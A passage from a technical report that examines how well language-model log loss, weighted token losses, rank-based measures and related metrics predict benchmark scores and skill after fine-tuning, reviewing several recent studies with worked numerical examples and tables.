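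Berta and colleagues found that the two errors reach their minimum at different times in training. In the image classifier they tracked, the version with the lowest overall loss did not have the lowest value of either error. They propose choosing the version with the lowest refinement error and then correcting its confidence.

Temperature scaling is one way to make the correction. It divides the logarithms of a model's probabilities by a constant, the temperature, and converts the results back into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. For the 85% model, a temperature of about 2.2 lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.85. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. The loss after this correction is an estimate of the refinement error.

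Token selection solves a different problem, which is that the rest of the text dilutes the tokens that depend on skill. The three models in the table were scored only on the answers, so there were no other tokens to remove. If the models had the same figures on LongPPL's key tokens, LongPPL would rank the least accurate model first.

An evaluator could fit a temperature for each model before comparing their losses on selected tokens. The evaluator would have to fit it on tokens of the same kind, because a model can be well calibrated on ordinary text and overconfident on tokens that depend on a distant passage. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident about names and underconfident about numbers. Berta and colleagues worked with classifiers, so their results don't show how much the correction would change a ranking of language models.

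Differences in calibration may often matter little. LongPPL correlated strongly with benchmark scores without any correction, so these differences can't have changed the ranking of those nine models very much. The risk is greater when comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one, since later training can make a model's confidence diverge from its accuracy.

### Progress that accuracy can't detect

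Sensitivity to probabilities is also the main advantage of log loss. Accuracy can't distinguish a model that is nowhere near the right answer from one that nearly has it. Suppose a model samples a five-token answer and has the same probability of getting each token right. If that probability rises from 10% to 30%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises only from 0.001% to 0.24%, so the model would probably score zero on a 100-question test both times. Its log loss on those tokens would fall from 2.3 to 1.2 nats per token.

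| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Chance of a fully right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would almost certainly score zero and the third would get about one answer right. The fourth would seem to have acquired the skill suddenly. But the loss falls by the same 0.69 nats from each model to the next, so a forecaster could extend the trend from the first three models to the fourth.

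*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) found this pattern in LaMDA, a family of Google models, on three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer. Models with up to 27 billion parameters got almost everything wrong, but their loss on the right answers was already falling as they got larger. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities come from the choice of measure, because token probabilities and loss improve smoothly where accuracy jumps.

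Loss can improve smoothly when only a model's calibration improves. A model that guesses between two answers with a confidence of 0.99 has an average loss of 2.31 nats. If it keeps guessing but lowers its confidence to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.71 while accuracy stays at 50%. Something similar seems to have happened on three multiple-choice BIG-Bench tasks. Larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, so the average log probabilities of the right and wrong answers moved together, and they separated only at the size where accuracy rose substantially. Comparing the log probabilities of right and wrong answers is therefore more informative than following the loss on the right answer alone.

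A continuous measure does not always remove a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models at intervals during training on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of exam questions. Accuracy began to improve only after the average loss on the pretraining text had fallen below a threshold, and so did two continuous measures, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities).

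*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared repeated training runs and found that their log losses on MMLU fell into two separate groups. Among low-scoring models, log loss also showed groups that were not visible in accuracy. But the runs' pretraining losses formed a single smooth cluster.

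## Weighted token losses as predictors of benchmark scores

Several 2024 papers found that plain average loss predicts benchmark scores well, but they either compared models trained on the same data or measured loss on text that resembled the benchmarks. The relationship is much weaker when neither condition holds. Researchers have tried to improve the predictions by measuring loss only on the correct answer, measuring it on a worked solution, or learning a weight for every token.

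### Models trained on the same data

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* provides the most detailed evidence for models with shared training data. Researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved each model about every 43 billion tokens and compared its training loss with its scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation between loss and score was −0.994 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The weakest correlation was −0.83, on a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

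Models of all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained longer scored about the same as a larger one with the same loss. Saved versions of one model aren't independent, but another 28 models, each trained from scratch, showed the same pattern.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. MMLU and C-Eval had the threshold already described, at a loss of about 2.2, and both versions of GSM8K had a similar one. None of the 28 extra models had a loss clearly below these thresholds, so a forecaster with only those models would have had no trend to extrapolate on these four benchmarks.

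A single average loss over both languages predicted scores in both. This fits the earlier explanation of the OPT results, that models trained on the same data learn things in roughly the same order. If the losses on different groups of tokens all fall together, the choice of weights makes little difference.

For *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), researchers trained 104 models on three data distributions and fitted a curve relating perplexity to the error rate averaged over many tasks. They used the curve to predict the average error of two larger training runs from experiments that took a twentieth of the compute.

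Scores on single tasks are harder to predict than averages across tasks, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Loss can still be informative when the linear fit is poor, because a curve with a threshold, like the one for MMLU, isn't a straight line.

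Shared training data seems to be the most important condition. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that pretraining loss corresponded to capability across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same.

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same data sources, mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of an everyday scene, and on BBH, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Among released models from several developers, they also found some with the same average loss but different scores on MMLU and BBH.

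### Text that matches the benchmark

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a close relationship between loss and benchmark scores, even across models with different training data. They tested 31 base models from many developers on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, they measured loss in bits per character on roughly 100 million characters of recent text: web pages for knowledge, Python code for coding, and research papers for mathematics. Every model had the same context window of 1,900 tokens.

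The correlation between average loss and average score was −0.93, and a straight line fit the scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. That error was measured on the same models used to fit the line, so it doesn't show how well the line would predict the scores of new models. Both figures are based on at most 19 models, because the specialized coding and mathematics models were tested only in their own area. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation is −0.97 to −0.82, so the relationship is strong even with so few models.

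Huang and colleagues found a significantly weaker relationship between loss and benchmark scores when the text didn't match the skill being tested, such as when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. MMLU scores had a correlation of −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks. When the models solved GSM8K problems by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone.

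Choosing which text to measure loss on is a coarse form of token weighting. Measuring loss only on mathematics papers gives every token in them a weight of 1 and every token on a web page a weight of 0. This may work because more of the tokens in a mathematics paper depend on mathematical skill. But a model trained on a lot of mathematics will also predict the vocabulary and style of such papers better, so its loss on them could track its benchmark scores even if few tokens depended on the skill.

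Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics results because they suspected the models had seen the test questions. To check, they averaged each model's loss over the 20% of tokens in each question to which it gave the lowest probability. An unusually low average suggests that the model has memorized the question. The Qwen models' averages were far lower than the others' on GSM8K and MATH, and their benchmark scores were higher than their loss on mathematics papers predicted. Average loss on fresh text can therefore reveal an inflated score, but it can't predict one.

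The study covered only base models, short contexts and skills that the models had already acquired, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that average loss is a poor guide to how well models use long documents. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) argues that code shouldn't be treated as a kind of natural language, because it has strict syntax and formally defined abstractions, and that the relationship needs to be tested separately for code.

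### Loss on the correct answer

The text that most closely matches a benchmark is the benchmark's own questions and answers. Answer-token loss is the average loss on the tokens of the correct answer, with the question given as context but left out of the average.

Developers use this loss to forecast accuracy in two steps, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* describes, citing Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. They predict the answer-token loss of a planned model from its training compute, or from its size and amount of data. They then convert that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Predicting loss first helps because loss can fall before accuracy starts to rise, as it did for LaMDA. Researchers also rank candidate training data in small experiments by the probability of the correct answer, which is less noisy than accuracy.

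Forecasts of this kind usually compare closely related models. When Ge and colleagues fitted one curve to several dozen unrelated base and chat models, answer-token loss predicted scores less accurately than the plain average loss on all six benchmarks. They attribute this to differences in the models' training data.

Wording is probably part of the problem. A chat model that usually begins with "The answer is" will give a low probability to a bare "B", even if B is the option it would choose. When the answer is only a token or two long, a preference like this can easily affect the loss more than differences in skill do.

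### Loss on a worked solution

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) scored worked solutions to reasoning problems instead of final answers alone. They wanted to use small models to choose training data for large ones. A small model's accuracy didn't help with that choice, because a model with 1 billion parameters can barely solve such problems. As its training continued, its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell slightly, while that of larger models rose.

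Their method, rBridge, has a frontier model (one of the most capable available) write out its reasoning for each benchmark question. The small model reads the question and the reasoning, and its loss on each token of the reasoning is multiplied by a weight:

$$\text{loss}_i = -\ln p_{\text{small}}(x_i) \times \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_{c \in x_i} p_{\text{frontier}}(c)$$

The sum runs over the letters c in token x_i, and |x_i| is the number of letters in the token. Each letter gets the probability that the frontier model assigned to the token containing it, so the method works even if the two models split text differently. The method then rescales the weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

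Suppose the frontier model had written the multiplication example from earlier, ending with the right answer, "408". If the weights were computed from only the five tokens in that table, "Since" and "25" would have a weight of 0, "425" and "408" would have 0.83, and "17" would have 1. This weighting removes the loss from choosing a different opening word, which has little to do with skill. But it also removes the loss on "25", the choice of method that raised the chance of success, and it would give full weight to any word ending that was easy to predict. The weights measure only how certain the frontier model was at each token, though Koh and colleagues treat them as a measure of relevance to the task.

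The main test measured how well each measure on a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model at the same point in training. Both models were saved at 15 points. The table gives the average R² (the share of variation in the large model's scores that a fitted curve explains) and the average error on points left out of the fit.

| Measure on the small model | R², all six tests | R², solutions or code supplied | R², multiple choice | Error in points, all six |
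|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 3.7 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 5.2 |
| Loss on worked reasoning, unweighted | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| Loss on worked reasoning, weighted | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.4 |

The middle columns are averages calculated from the published values. GSM8K and MATH come with worked solutions, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems, comes with code. The other three tests are multiple choice.

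Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing the short answers to multiple-choice questions with worked reasoning. Where the benchmark already supplied a solution, the frontier model's version was only slightly better. The weights added less than 0.01 to the average R², which is too little to matter with 15 data points. These results are good evidence for choosing a suitable text but give little support for weighting its tokens.

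Even the high R² values are weaker evidence than they seem, because each model's 15 versions come from a single training run, in which the small model's loss fell while the large model's scores rose. The number of training tokens might have predicted the scores about as well, but it wasn't among the measures compared.

Koh and colleagues also ranked 25 training datasets, which is a harder test because progress during training can't explain the result. Using models with fewer than 100 million parameters, rBridge ordered 80.8% of dataset pairs the same way as the scores of 1.2-billion-parameter models, compared with 50% for guessing. To reach a given accuracy, it needed at most a hundredth of the compute needed by the best of five other measures, which included the probability of the correct answer. The ranking used only two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and CommonsenseQA, both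 multiple choice, the format where worked reasoning had helped most.

A third experiment used curves fitted to models trained on one dataset to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. The predictions were within 1.5 points on four benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA the predicted score was 54.3% and the actual score was 44.6%. So even on well-chosen text, the same loss can correspond to quite different scores if the training data changes.

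### Learning the weights from benchmark scores

rBridge sets its weights without looking at any model's score. Ge and colleagues did the opposite and searched for whatever weights best predicted the scores. They call the resulting list of weights a Capability Salience Vector. For each model m, they compute a weighted loss C_m on a fixed text, using the same formula as for weighted training but dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. A sigmoid then converts C_m into a predicted score A_m:

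$$A_m = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{-\alpha(C_m-\beta)}}$$

Here γ is the score a model would get by guessing, β sets the curve's position, and α sets its steepness. If the weights are positive, α is negative, because a lower loss should mean a higher score.

The text consists of 550 examples, mostly from the benchmarks' own validation sets. To compare models with different tokenizers, Ge and colleagues spread each token's loss evenly over its characters and add the characters up again according to one shared tokenizer. They then repeat three steps:

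1. A scoring model reads the text and gives every token a weight. It is a 1.8-billion-parameter language model whose output layer they replaced with one that produces a single number. Only this new layer can change.
2. Keeping the weights fixed, they compute each training model's weighted loss and find the values of α and β that predict the scores with the smallest squared error.
3. Keeping the curve fixed, they adjust the new layer to reduce the same error, which changes the weights.

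In the invented example at the start of the report, models A and B both had an average loss of 1.015, so no curve could predict different scores for them from that average. If the skill-dependent tokens have a weight of 10 and the others keep a weight of 1, A's weighted loss is 1.24 and B's is 2.14. If A scores higher on the benchmark, the third step will increase the weight of the skill-dependent tokens relative to the others.

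Ge and colleagues fitted the weights on 38 models, used 11 more for validation, and tested the predictions on 10 larger models. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error. CMMLU, like C-Eval, is a set of Chinese exam questions.

| Benchmark | Learned weights | Plain average | Answer-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
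| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Learned weights predicted scores much better than the plain average did on every benchmark except HellaSwag. But the plain average did surprisingly badly. A guess that Yi-1.5-34B, Qwen2-72B and their chat versions would each score the same as the largest related model in the training set would have had a typical error of 9.8 points on MMLU and 9.3 on GSM8K. Those errors, for these four models, are well below the plain average's errors on the full test set.

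The plain average had a typical error of only 3.1 points in the study by Huang and colleagues, but under easier conditions. That study used only base models, while about half of the models in the study by Ge and colleagues are chat models, whose probabilities may no longer match how often they are right. Huang and colleagues also matched the text to each area, while Ge and colleagues averaged over one mixture for all six tests. Huang and colleagues used far more text, too. They found that the correlation kept strengthening up to about 3 million characters, and the 550 examples used by Ge and colleagues would reach that total only if they averaged about 5,500 characters each. Finally, Huang and colleagues measured error on models used in the fit, while Ge and colleagues measured it on larger models left out of the fit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that learned weights would beat a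 plain average on well-chosen text.

Ge and colleagues also tested the method on the two series of models they had trained on different mixtures of data. The predictions were typically off by about 1 point. But the fit included the first 50,000 training steps of both series, so the experiment shows that the method can extend a curve from its early part, not that it works on unfamiliar training data.

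### What the learned weights may have found

The method has many more parameters than training models. A single layer produces all the weights, so the method can't choose each one freely, but a layer of this kind typically has a thousand or more parameters. The 38 training models come from only five developers, and many are base and chat versions of the same model. Every test model also has smaller relatives in the training set, so we don't know how well the weights would work for a new developer's models.

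The four Yi and Qwen test models also had similar MMLU scores, between 76% and 84%, so guessing 80% for each would have given a typical error of 3.3 points. Nobody could have known in advance to guess 80%, and predicting the general level is useful. But a prediction error of 3.8 points is too large for picking the best of several strong models.

I think the choice of text is a more serious problem. A model that has trained on questions like those in a benchmark will probably have a lower loss on the benchmark's validation examples and a higher score on its test. The weights could then favour tokens that reflect familiarity with the benchmark, such as its formatting, rather than skill. Huang and colleagues found signs of such training in an earlier generation of Qwen models, and both the training and test sets here include newer Qwen models.

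The weights seem sensible in the paper's one published example, a text in which several people swap coloured balls. Ge and colleagues report that the highest weights fall on tokens that require keeping track of earlier swaps. They didn't check whether changing these tokens would change a model's answer, so we can't say whether these are critical tokens.

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, searched for predictive tokens on a much larger scale. They looked through 8.45 billion tokens of ordinary text for those whose perplexity predicted the scores of 32 models on each of 89 benchmarks. They kept the tokens most strongly correlated with the scores, then added them one at a time to a regression until the fit stopped improving enough to justify another token. They call the selected tokens the benchmark's signature.

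For most tokens, perplexity had little correlation with the benchmark scores, but for a few the correlation was strong. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that only a small fraction of tokens helps predict the scores. But chance would produce a similar pattern. If perplexity were unrelated to the scores, about 35,000 of the 8.45 billion tokens would still have a correlation of −0.7 or stronger across 32 models. Wu and colleagues also report that the method worked on unseen models, which is better evidence than the distribution of correlations.

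The signatures also show that a token can predict a score without depending on the skill the benchmark is meant to test. For knowledge benchmarks, the selected text tended to be about the same subject as the benchmark. For logical reasoning, the selected text had little to do with logic, and signatures often included numerals, punctuation-like syntax and connecting words. Wu and colleagues suggest that such tokens reflect other things the benchmark requires, such as following instructions and handling the format.

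Benchmark scores depend a lot on the test's format. Wu and colleagues found that models' scores on MMLU's history questions were more closely related to their scores on MMLU's chemistry questions than to those on another history benchmark. In tests by Ge and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 29% on HellaSwag, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The models Huang and colleagues tested, including that one, averaged over 80%. Weights that predict a benchmark score perfectly would also have to predict how well each model performs on that version of the test.

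### Ranks instead of probabilities

Weighting tokens does nothing about the other weakness of log loss, that it depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether its best guess is right. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separate the two by using the rank of the right token. If the model gives e other tokens a higher probability than the right one, the token's rank error is e. They group all tokens by rank error and split the average loss exactly into three parts:

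$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_e p_e \ln p_e}_{\text{error-entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_e p_e \ln\frac{p_e}{q_e}}_{\text{self-alignment}} - \underbrace{\ln C}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Here p_e is the share of tokens with rank error e. The model's probabilities for the right tokens in each group are averaged with a geometric mean. C is the sum of these averages over all the groups, and q_e is the average for group e divided by C.

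Suppose a model ranks the right token first 70% of the time, second 20% and third 10%, and the typical probabilities it gives that token at those ranks are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05. The average loss is 1.037 nats, made up of 0.802 from error-entropy, 0.012 from self-alignment and 0.223 from the confidence term. If the model becomes overconfident and the probabilities change to 0.80, 0.05 and 0.01, the average loss rises to 1.216, but the error-entropy stays at 0.802 because the ranks haven't changed.

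Yan and colleagues measured these parts in 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families. Error-entropy fell as models grew, following a power law, while the other parts showed no consistent trend. Across all the models, the power law explained slightly more of the variation in error-entropy than in loss (86% against 84% on Wikipedia, 90% against 87% on web pages, and 72% against 67% on code). Within single families, the power law sometimes fit loss better.

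They consider error-entropy the part that best reflects a model's performance, but it measures how consistent the ranks are rather than how good they are. If the right token always ranked second, error-entropy would be zero even though the model's first guess was always wrong. It also counts every token equally, so easy tokens can hide a missing skill just as they do in the average loss.

*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) uses a more direct measure, whether the right token ranks near the top. This measure also improves with model size along a power law, which fits about as well as the one for loss (R² of about 0.99). Both papers relate ranks to model size, but neither shows that ranks predict benchmark scores better than loss does.

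### How the methods compare

The table includes LongPPL, which uses the same idea for long documents.

| Measure | Tokens that count | What it requires | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | All, equally | Text that matches the skill, or models with the same training data | Correlation of −0.93 with average scores for up to 19 base models | Much weaker when neither condition holds |
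| Answer-token loss | The correct answer | Questions with answers | Used to forecast accuracy from smaller related models | Errors of 18 to 31 points across model families |
| rBridge | Worked reasoning, weighted by a frontier model's confidence | A frontier model's solutions | Ordered 80.8% of pairs of training datasets correctly | The weights added little to the choice of text |
| Capability Salience Vector | All, with learned weights | Losses and scores for dozens of models | Error of 3.8 points on MMLU, against 15.5 for the plain average | Text from the benchmarks, and no unfamiliar model families |
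| Benchmark signatures | A few selected from billions | Losses on a huge text, and scores for many models | Predictive tokens found for 89 benchmarks | Far more tokens than models |
| Error-entropy | All, by rank | The right token's rank and probability at each position | Follows model size slightly more closely than loss | No test against benchmark scores |
| LongPPL | Tokens that depend on distant text | An evaluator model with a long context window | Correlations of −0.90 to −0.96 for nine models | Few models, and useful only for long texts |

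These results come from different models and benchmarks, so we can't use them to determine which measure is best. Nobody seems to have computed all the measures for the same models. The most useful missing comparison is between learned weights and a plain average on text matched to each benchmark. The weights would have to come from text unrelated to the benchmarks, and the fit would have to leave out every model from one developer.

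rBridge needs a test on finished models from different developers, since its published results come from models trained for controlled comparisons. There also seems to be no test of whether the tokens with the highest learned weights are the ones that change an answer when replaced. And although ranks could be computed on only the skill-dependent tokens, which would address both dilution and differences in confidence, no one appears to have compared such a measure with benchmark scores.

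## From a base model's loss to its skill after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that the base model rarely shows. Developers who publish a model's parameters therefore have to judge beforehand what others could train it to do, because anyone can then train the model further and nobody can withdraw the copies.

Developers can directly test how skilled a base model would become by fine-tuning it on each skill of concern, but this takes money, time and suitable training data. Measuring average loss is much cheaper. For example, a developer could measure a model's loss on computer-security papers and, if it is high, assume that the model would be hard to train for hacking.

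Two properties of a base model affect its skill after fine-tuning. Present skill is what the model can already do, including things it does only once in a thousand attempts. Ease of learning is how much it improves with a given amount of further training. Suppose two base models each solve 5% of a set of problems, and after fine-tuning on the same 1,000 solutions, one solves 20% and the other 40%. The better model may have started with more skill than its 5% score reflected, or it may have learned more from the same examples.

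Loss on a fixed text depends only on the probabilities a model currently assigns, not on how those probabilities change when training updates the parameters. Ease of learning does depend on that change, so two models could assign the same probability to every token in the text and still learn at different rates.

### When a higher loss led to better results

Weight decay is a training setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step:

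$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta' - \gamma\lambda\theta$$

Here θ is a parameter before the step, θ′ is its value after the ordinary update, γ is the learning rate (the size of the steps), and λ is the weight decay, commonly 0.1 by default. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the value of λ that gives the lowest loss also gives the best model after fine-tuning.

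They trained five groups of models, using the designs of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. Within each group, they meant to vary only the weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of questions with worked reasoning, in fields such as mathematics and medicine.

| Group | Training tokens | Settings tried | Weight decay with lowest loss | Weight decay with best reasoning after fine-tuning |
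|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5B | 10 billion | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1B | 20 billion | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4B | 80 billion | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 30 billion | 11 (5 fine-tuned) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 210 billion | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the setting with the lowest loss did not perform best after fine-tuning. The mismatch between loss and fine-tuned performance was clearest in the last group. For that group, Han and colleagues also report average accuracy on five commonsense and science benchmarks before fine-tuning.

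| Weight decay | Average loss | Perplexity | Benchmarks before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 13.6 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 13.7 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 15.0 | 56% |

The model with the default setting was the best of the three on both measures, but the other two did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. This suggests that they learned more easily, but doesn't prove it, because the benchmarks don't test the kind of reasoning the models then learned, and the models may have differed in that skill beforehand.

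The models in this comparison may differ in more than weight decay, because Han and colleagues took the one with a weight decay of 0.1 from an earlier project and trained the others themselves. But they also found a conflict between the base models' loss and their results after fine-tuning in the two smaller Llama groups, where they trained every model. The advantage of higher weight decay also persisted when they changed the learning rate and batch size used in fine-tuning.

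Lower average loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, and an extreme weight decay of 10 made the loss much worse. But each correlation is based on at most ten fine-tuned models, and leaving out a single model could change the correlation's sign. Han and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, and they think lower loss may matter more than ease of learning in very large models with long training.

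In the earlier comparison of models with the same training data, average loss predicted scores well before any further training. But here it did not identify the best model for fine-tuning, even though the models within each group shared their data and design, apart from possible differences in the borrowed ones.

### Fifty versions of one model

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, found that average loss could be a misleading guide to a model's skill after fine-tuning. They trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, varying the training task, the learning rate and the mixture of text. They then fine-tuned each version on commonsense questions, questions with a retrieved document, and questions to answer from memory.

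For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of versions, they checked whether a measure taken before fine-tuning picked the one that did better afterwards. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on commonsense questions | 57% | 57% | 53% |
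| Score on questions with a document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Score on questions from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

Of two versions, the one with lower perplexity usually did worse after fine-tuning, partly because the versions had been trained on different tasks. Some had been trained to fill in short passages hidden in the middle of a text, which seems to prepare a model well for fine-tuning but not for predicting the next token. One of these had the worst ordinary perplexity of all 50 versions but one of the best commonsense scores after fine-tuning, at 75.4.

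That can't be the whole explanation, because the learning rate had a similar effect among versions trained on the same task and text. For each of the seven training tasks, the version with the highest learning rate had a worse perplexity than the one with the lowest, but a better commonsense score after fine-tuning. The gain was more than 5 points for one of the mixed tasks, but only about 1 point for ordinary next-token prediction, which is how developers train most language models. So the finding that perplexity is worse than guessing may not apply to a set of ordinary models.

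Perplexity on hidden passages predicted skill after fine-tuning much better, even though Zeng and colleagues computed it on the same collection of text, the Pile. A different loss can therefore be a better guide. But the hidden passages were random, so the result doesn't show that skill-dependent tokens made the difference. The measure may have favoured versions trained to fill in passages, and those versions tended to do well after fine-tuning.

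The models' scores before fine-tuning, measured with a few solved examples in the prompt, did not reliably predict their scores afterward either. When two versions were compared on answering questions from memory, the one that scored higher before fine-tuning also scored higher after it only 47% of the time. This could be because some versions learn more easily than others, or because the prompt fails to show what a model can do. One version answered only 1.2% of the questions correctly from memory before fine-tuning, when most got around 20%, yet it scored 70.2 on commonsense after fine-tuning, within the range of the others.

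Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine all five measures. It was right for 73% to 75% of pairs, so it is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but it was wrong about one time in four.

### Equal predictions, different representations

The strongest evidence that loss can't capture ease of learning comes from artificial text. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict a hidden token from the text on both sides. They generated the text from known rules, so they could calculate the true probabilities and the lowest possible loss.

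To see what the models could learn next, the researchers used a limited form of fine-tuning. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. The tasks in the table involved identifying grammatical categories in sentences from a random grammar. The lowest possible loss on these sentences was 3.196 nats.

| Source of the representations | Average loss | Task A | Task B |
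|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an added goal of harming later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row describes an imaginary model whose representations are just the true probabilities. It predicts perfectly, but a classifier learned less from it than from either trained model.

Token weighting can't fix this. At every position, the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss that any model can reach. The imaginary model will therefore do at least as well as the trained ones on whichever positions an evaluator picks, as long as the weights don't depend on which token came next. Liu and colleagues don't discuss token weighting, but their result implies that even the best choice of tokens would rank these models wrongly.

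The two trained models are a less clear case, with losses 0.008 and 0.010 nats above the minimum. If all of that excess fell on 1% of the tokens, it would average about 1 nat on each of them, so a weighted loss could in principle distinguish the two models.

Liu and colleagues give a simple example of how two models can predict equally well but learn different things. Each sentence is a row of left and right brackets, with equal numbers of each, and one bracket is hidden. One model can find the hidden bracket by counting. If the visible brackets include one more right than left, the hidden one must be a left. Another model could predict just as perfectly by fitting the same sentences with a large number of random features. If the next task is to say by how much the numbers of left and right brackets differ in any random row, the first model already computes that difference, but the second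 has learned nothing that helps.

In this example, the counting solution is also the flattest: small changes to its parameters raise the loss least. Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest solution transfers to the new task, and their experiments showed a similar pattern. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model scored 55.7% and the deliberately harmed one 50.2%. The harmed model's loss also had more than twice the curvature of the ordinary model's, meaning that it rose more sharply when the parameters changed. Larger models and longer training also improved later results when the loss had almost stopped falling.

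*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, accurate prediction gives a model representations that a linear classifier can learn from. But prediction accuracy usually doesn't determine a single set of representations, so equally accurate models may have different ones.

Real models are far from the lowest possible loss, and Liu and colleagues concede that nobody can yet run the same test on real text. The weight-decay study by Han and colleagues offers some indirect support. They trained linear classifiers to recognize a text's topic and sentiment from their models' representations. The classifiers were generally more accurate when the model had been trained with higher weight decay, and their accuracy correlated strongly with the models' results after fine-tuning. This is only a correlation, as they point out, but it suggests that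 the models' representations differed in ways that the average loss doesn't reveal.

### Whether sampling can find a good answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. If all its solutions to a problem are wrong, none has an advantage over the others, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore has to give good answers enough probability to produce one in a reasonable number of attempts.

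Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, call this coverage. They define it by comparing the model with a reference distribution π, which stands for the training data and is assumed to include good answers:

$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here x is a question, y is an answer drawn from the reference distribution, and π̂ is the model. The formula gives the share of reference answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the reference distribution. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

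In this example with invented numbers, two models each face ten problems, and each problem has exactly one right solution.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right solution | 13.5% on all ten | nearly 100% on nine, 0.0045% on one |
| Average loss per solution | 2 nats | 1 nat |
| Problems solved on average, one attempt | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved on average, 100 attempts | 10.0 | 9.0 |
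| Cov with N = 100 | 0% | 10% |

D has the lower loss and is much better with a single attempt. With 100 attempts, C solves every problem, while D almost never solves the tenth. If reinforcement learning uses that many attempts per problem, C has correct answers to learn from on all of them.

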